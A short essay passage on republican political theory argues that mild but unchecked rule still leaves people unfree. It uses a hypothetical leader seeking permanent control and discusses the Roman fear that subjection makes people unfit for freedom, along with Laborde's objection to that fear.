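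Republicans can agree that mild rule is far better than harsh rule and still deny that it makes people free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of them value being left alone as well as being independent, partly because few people would want to live under rules that regulated every detail of their lives, even if those rules were fair and publicly known.

The disagreement matters more before a ruler becomes irremovable. Suppose a popular leader promises to govern gently if people let him take permanent control, and the alternative is an unstable country with a risk of civil war. People who cared only about how likely the ruler was to interfere with them might accept, if the promise was believable. A republican would consider losing independence a serious loss even if the leader was certain to keep his word. Both should doubt the promise, because nobody could hold him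 to it afterwards.

Mild rule also has an advantage if the ruler proves less secure than he thought, for example because his AI fails or a foreign enemy defeats him. People who had kept their languages, schools, religions and clubs would be much better able to govern themselves than the survivors of a terror. Roman writers feared that long subjection made people unfit for freedom. Laborde objects that this idea made it harder to challenge those who said enslaved people were not ready to be free, and that it ignored how regularly enslaved people revolted.
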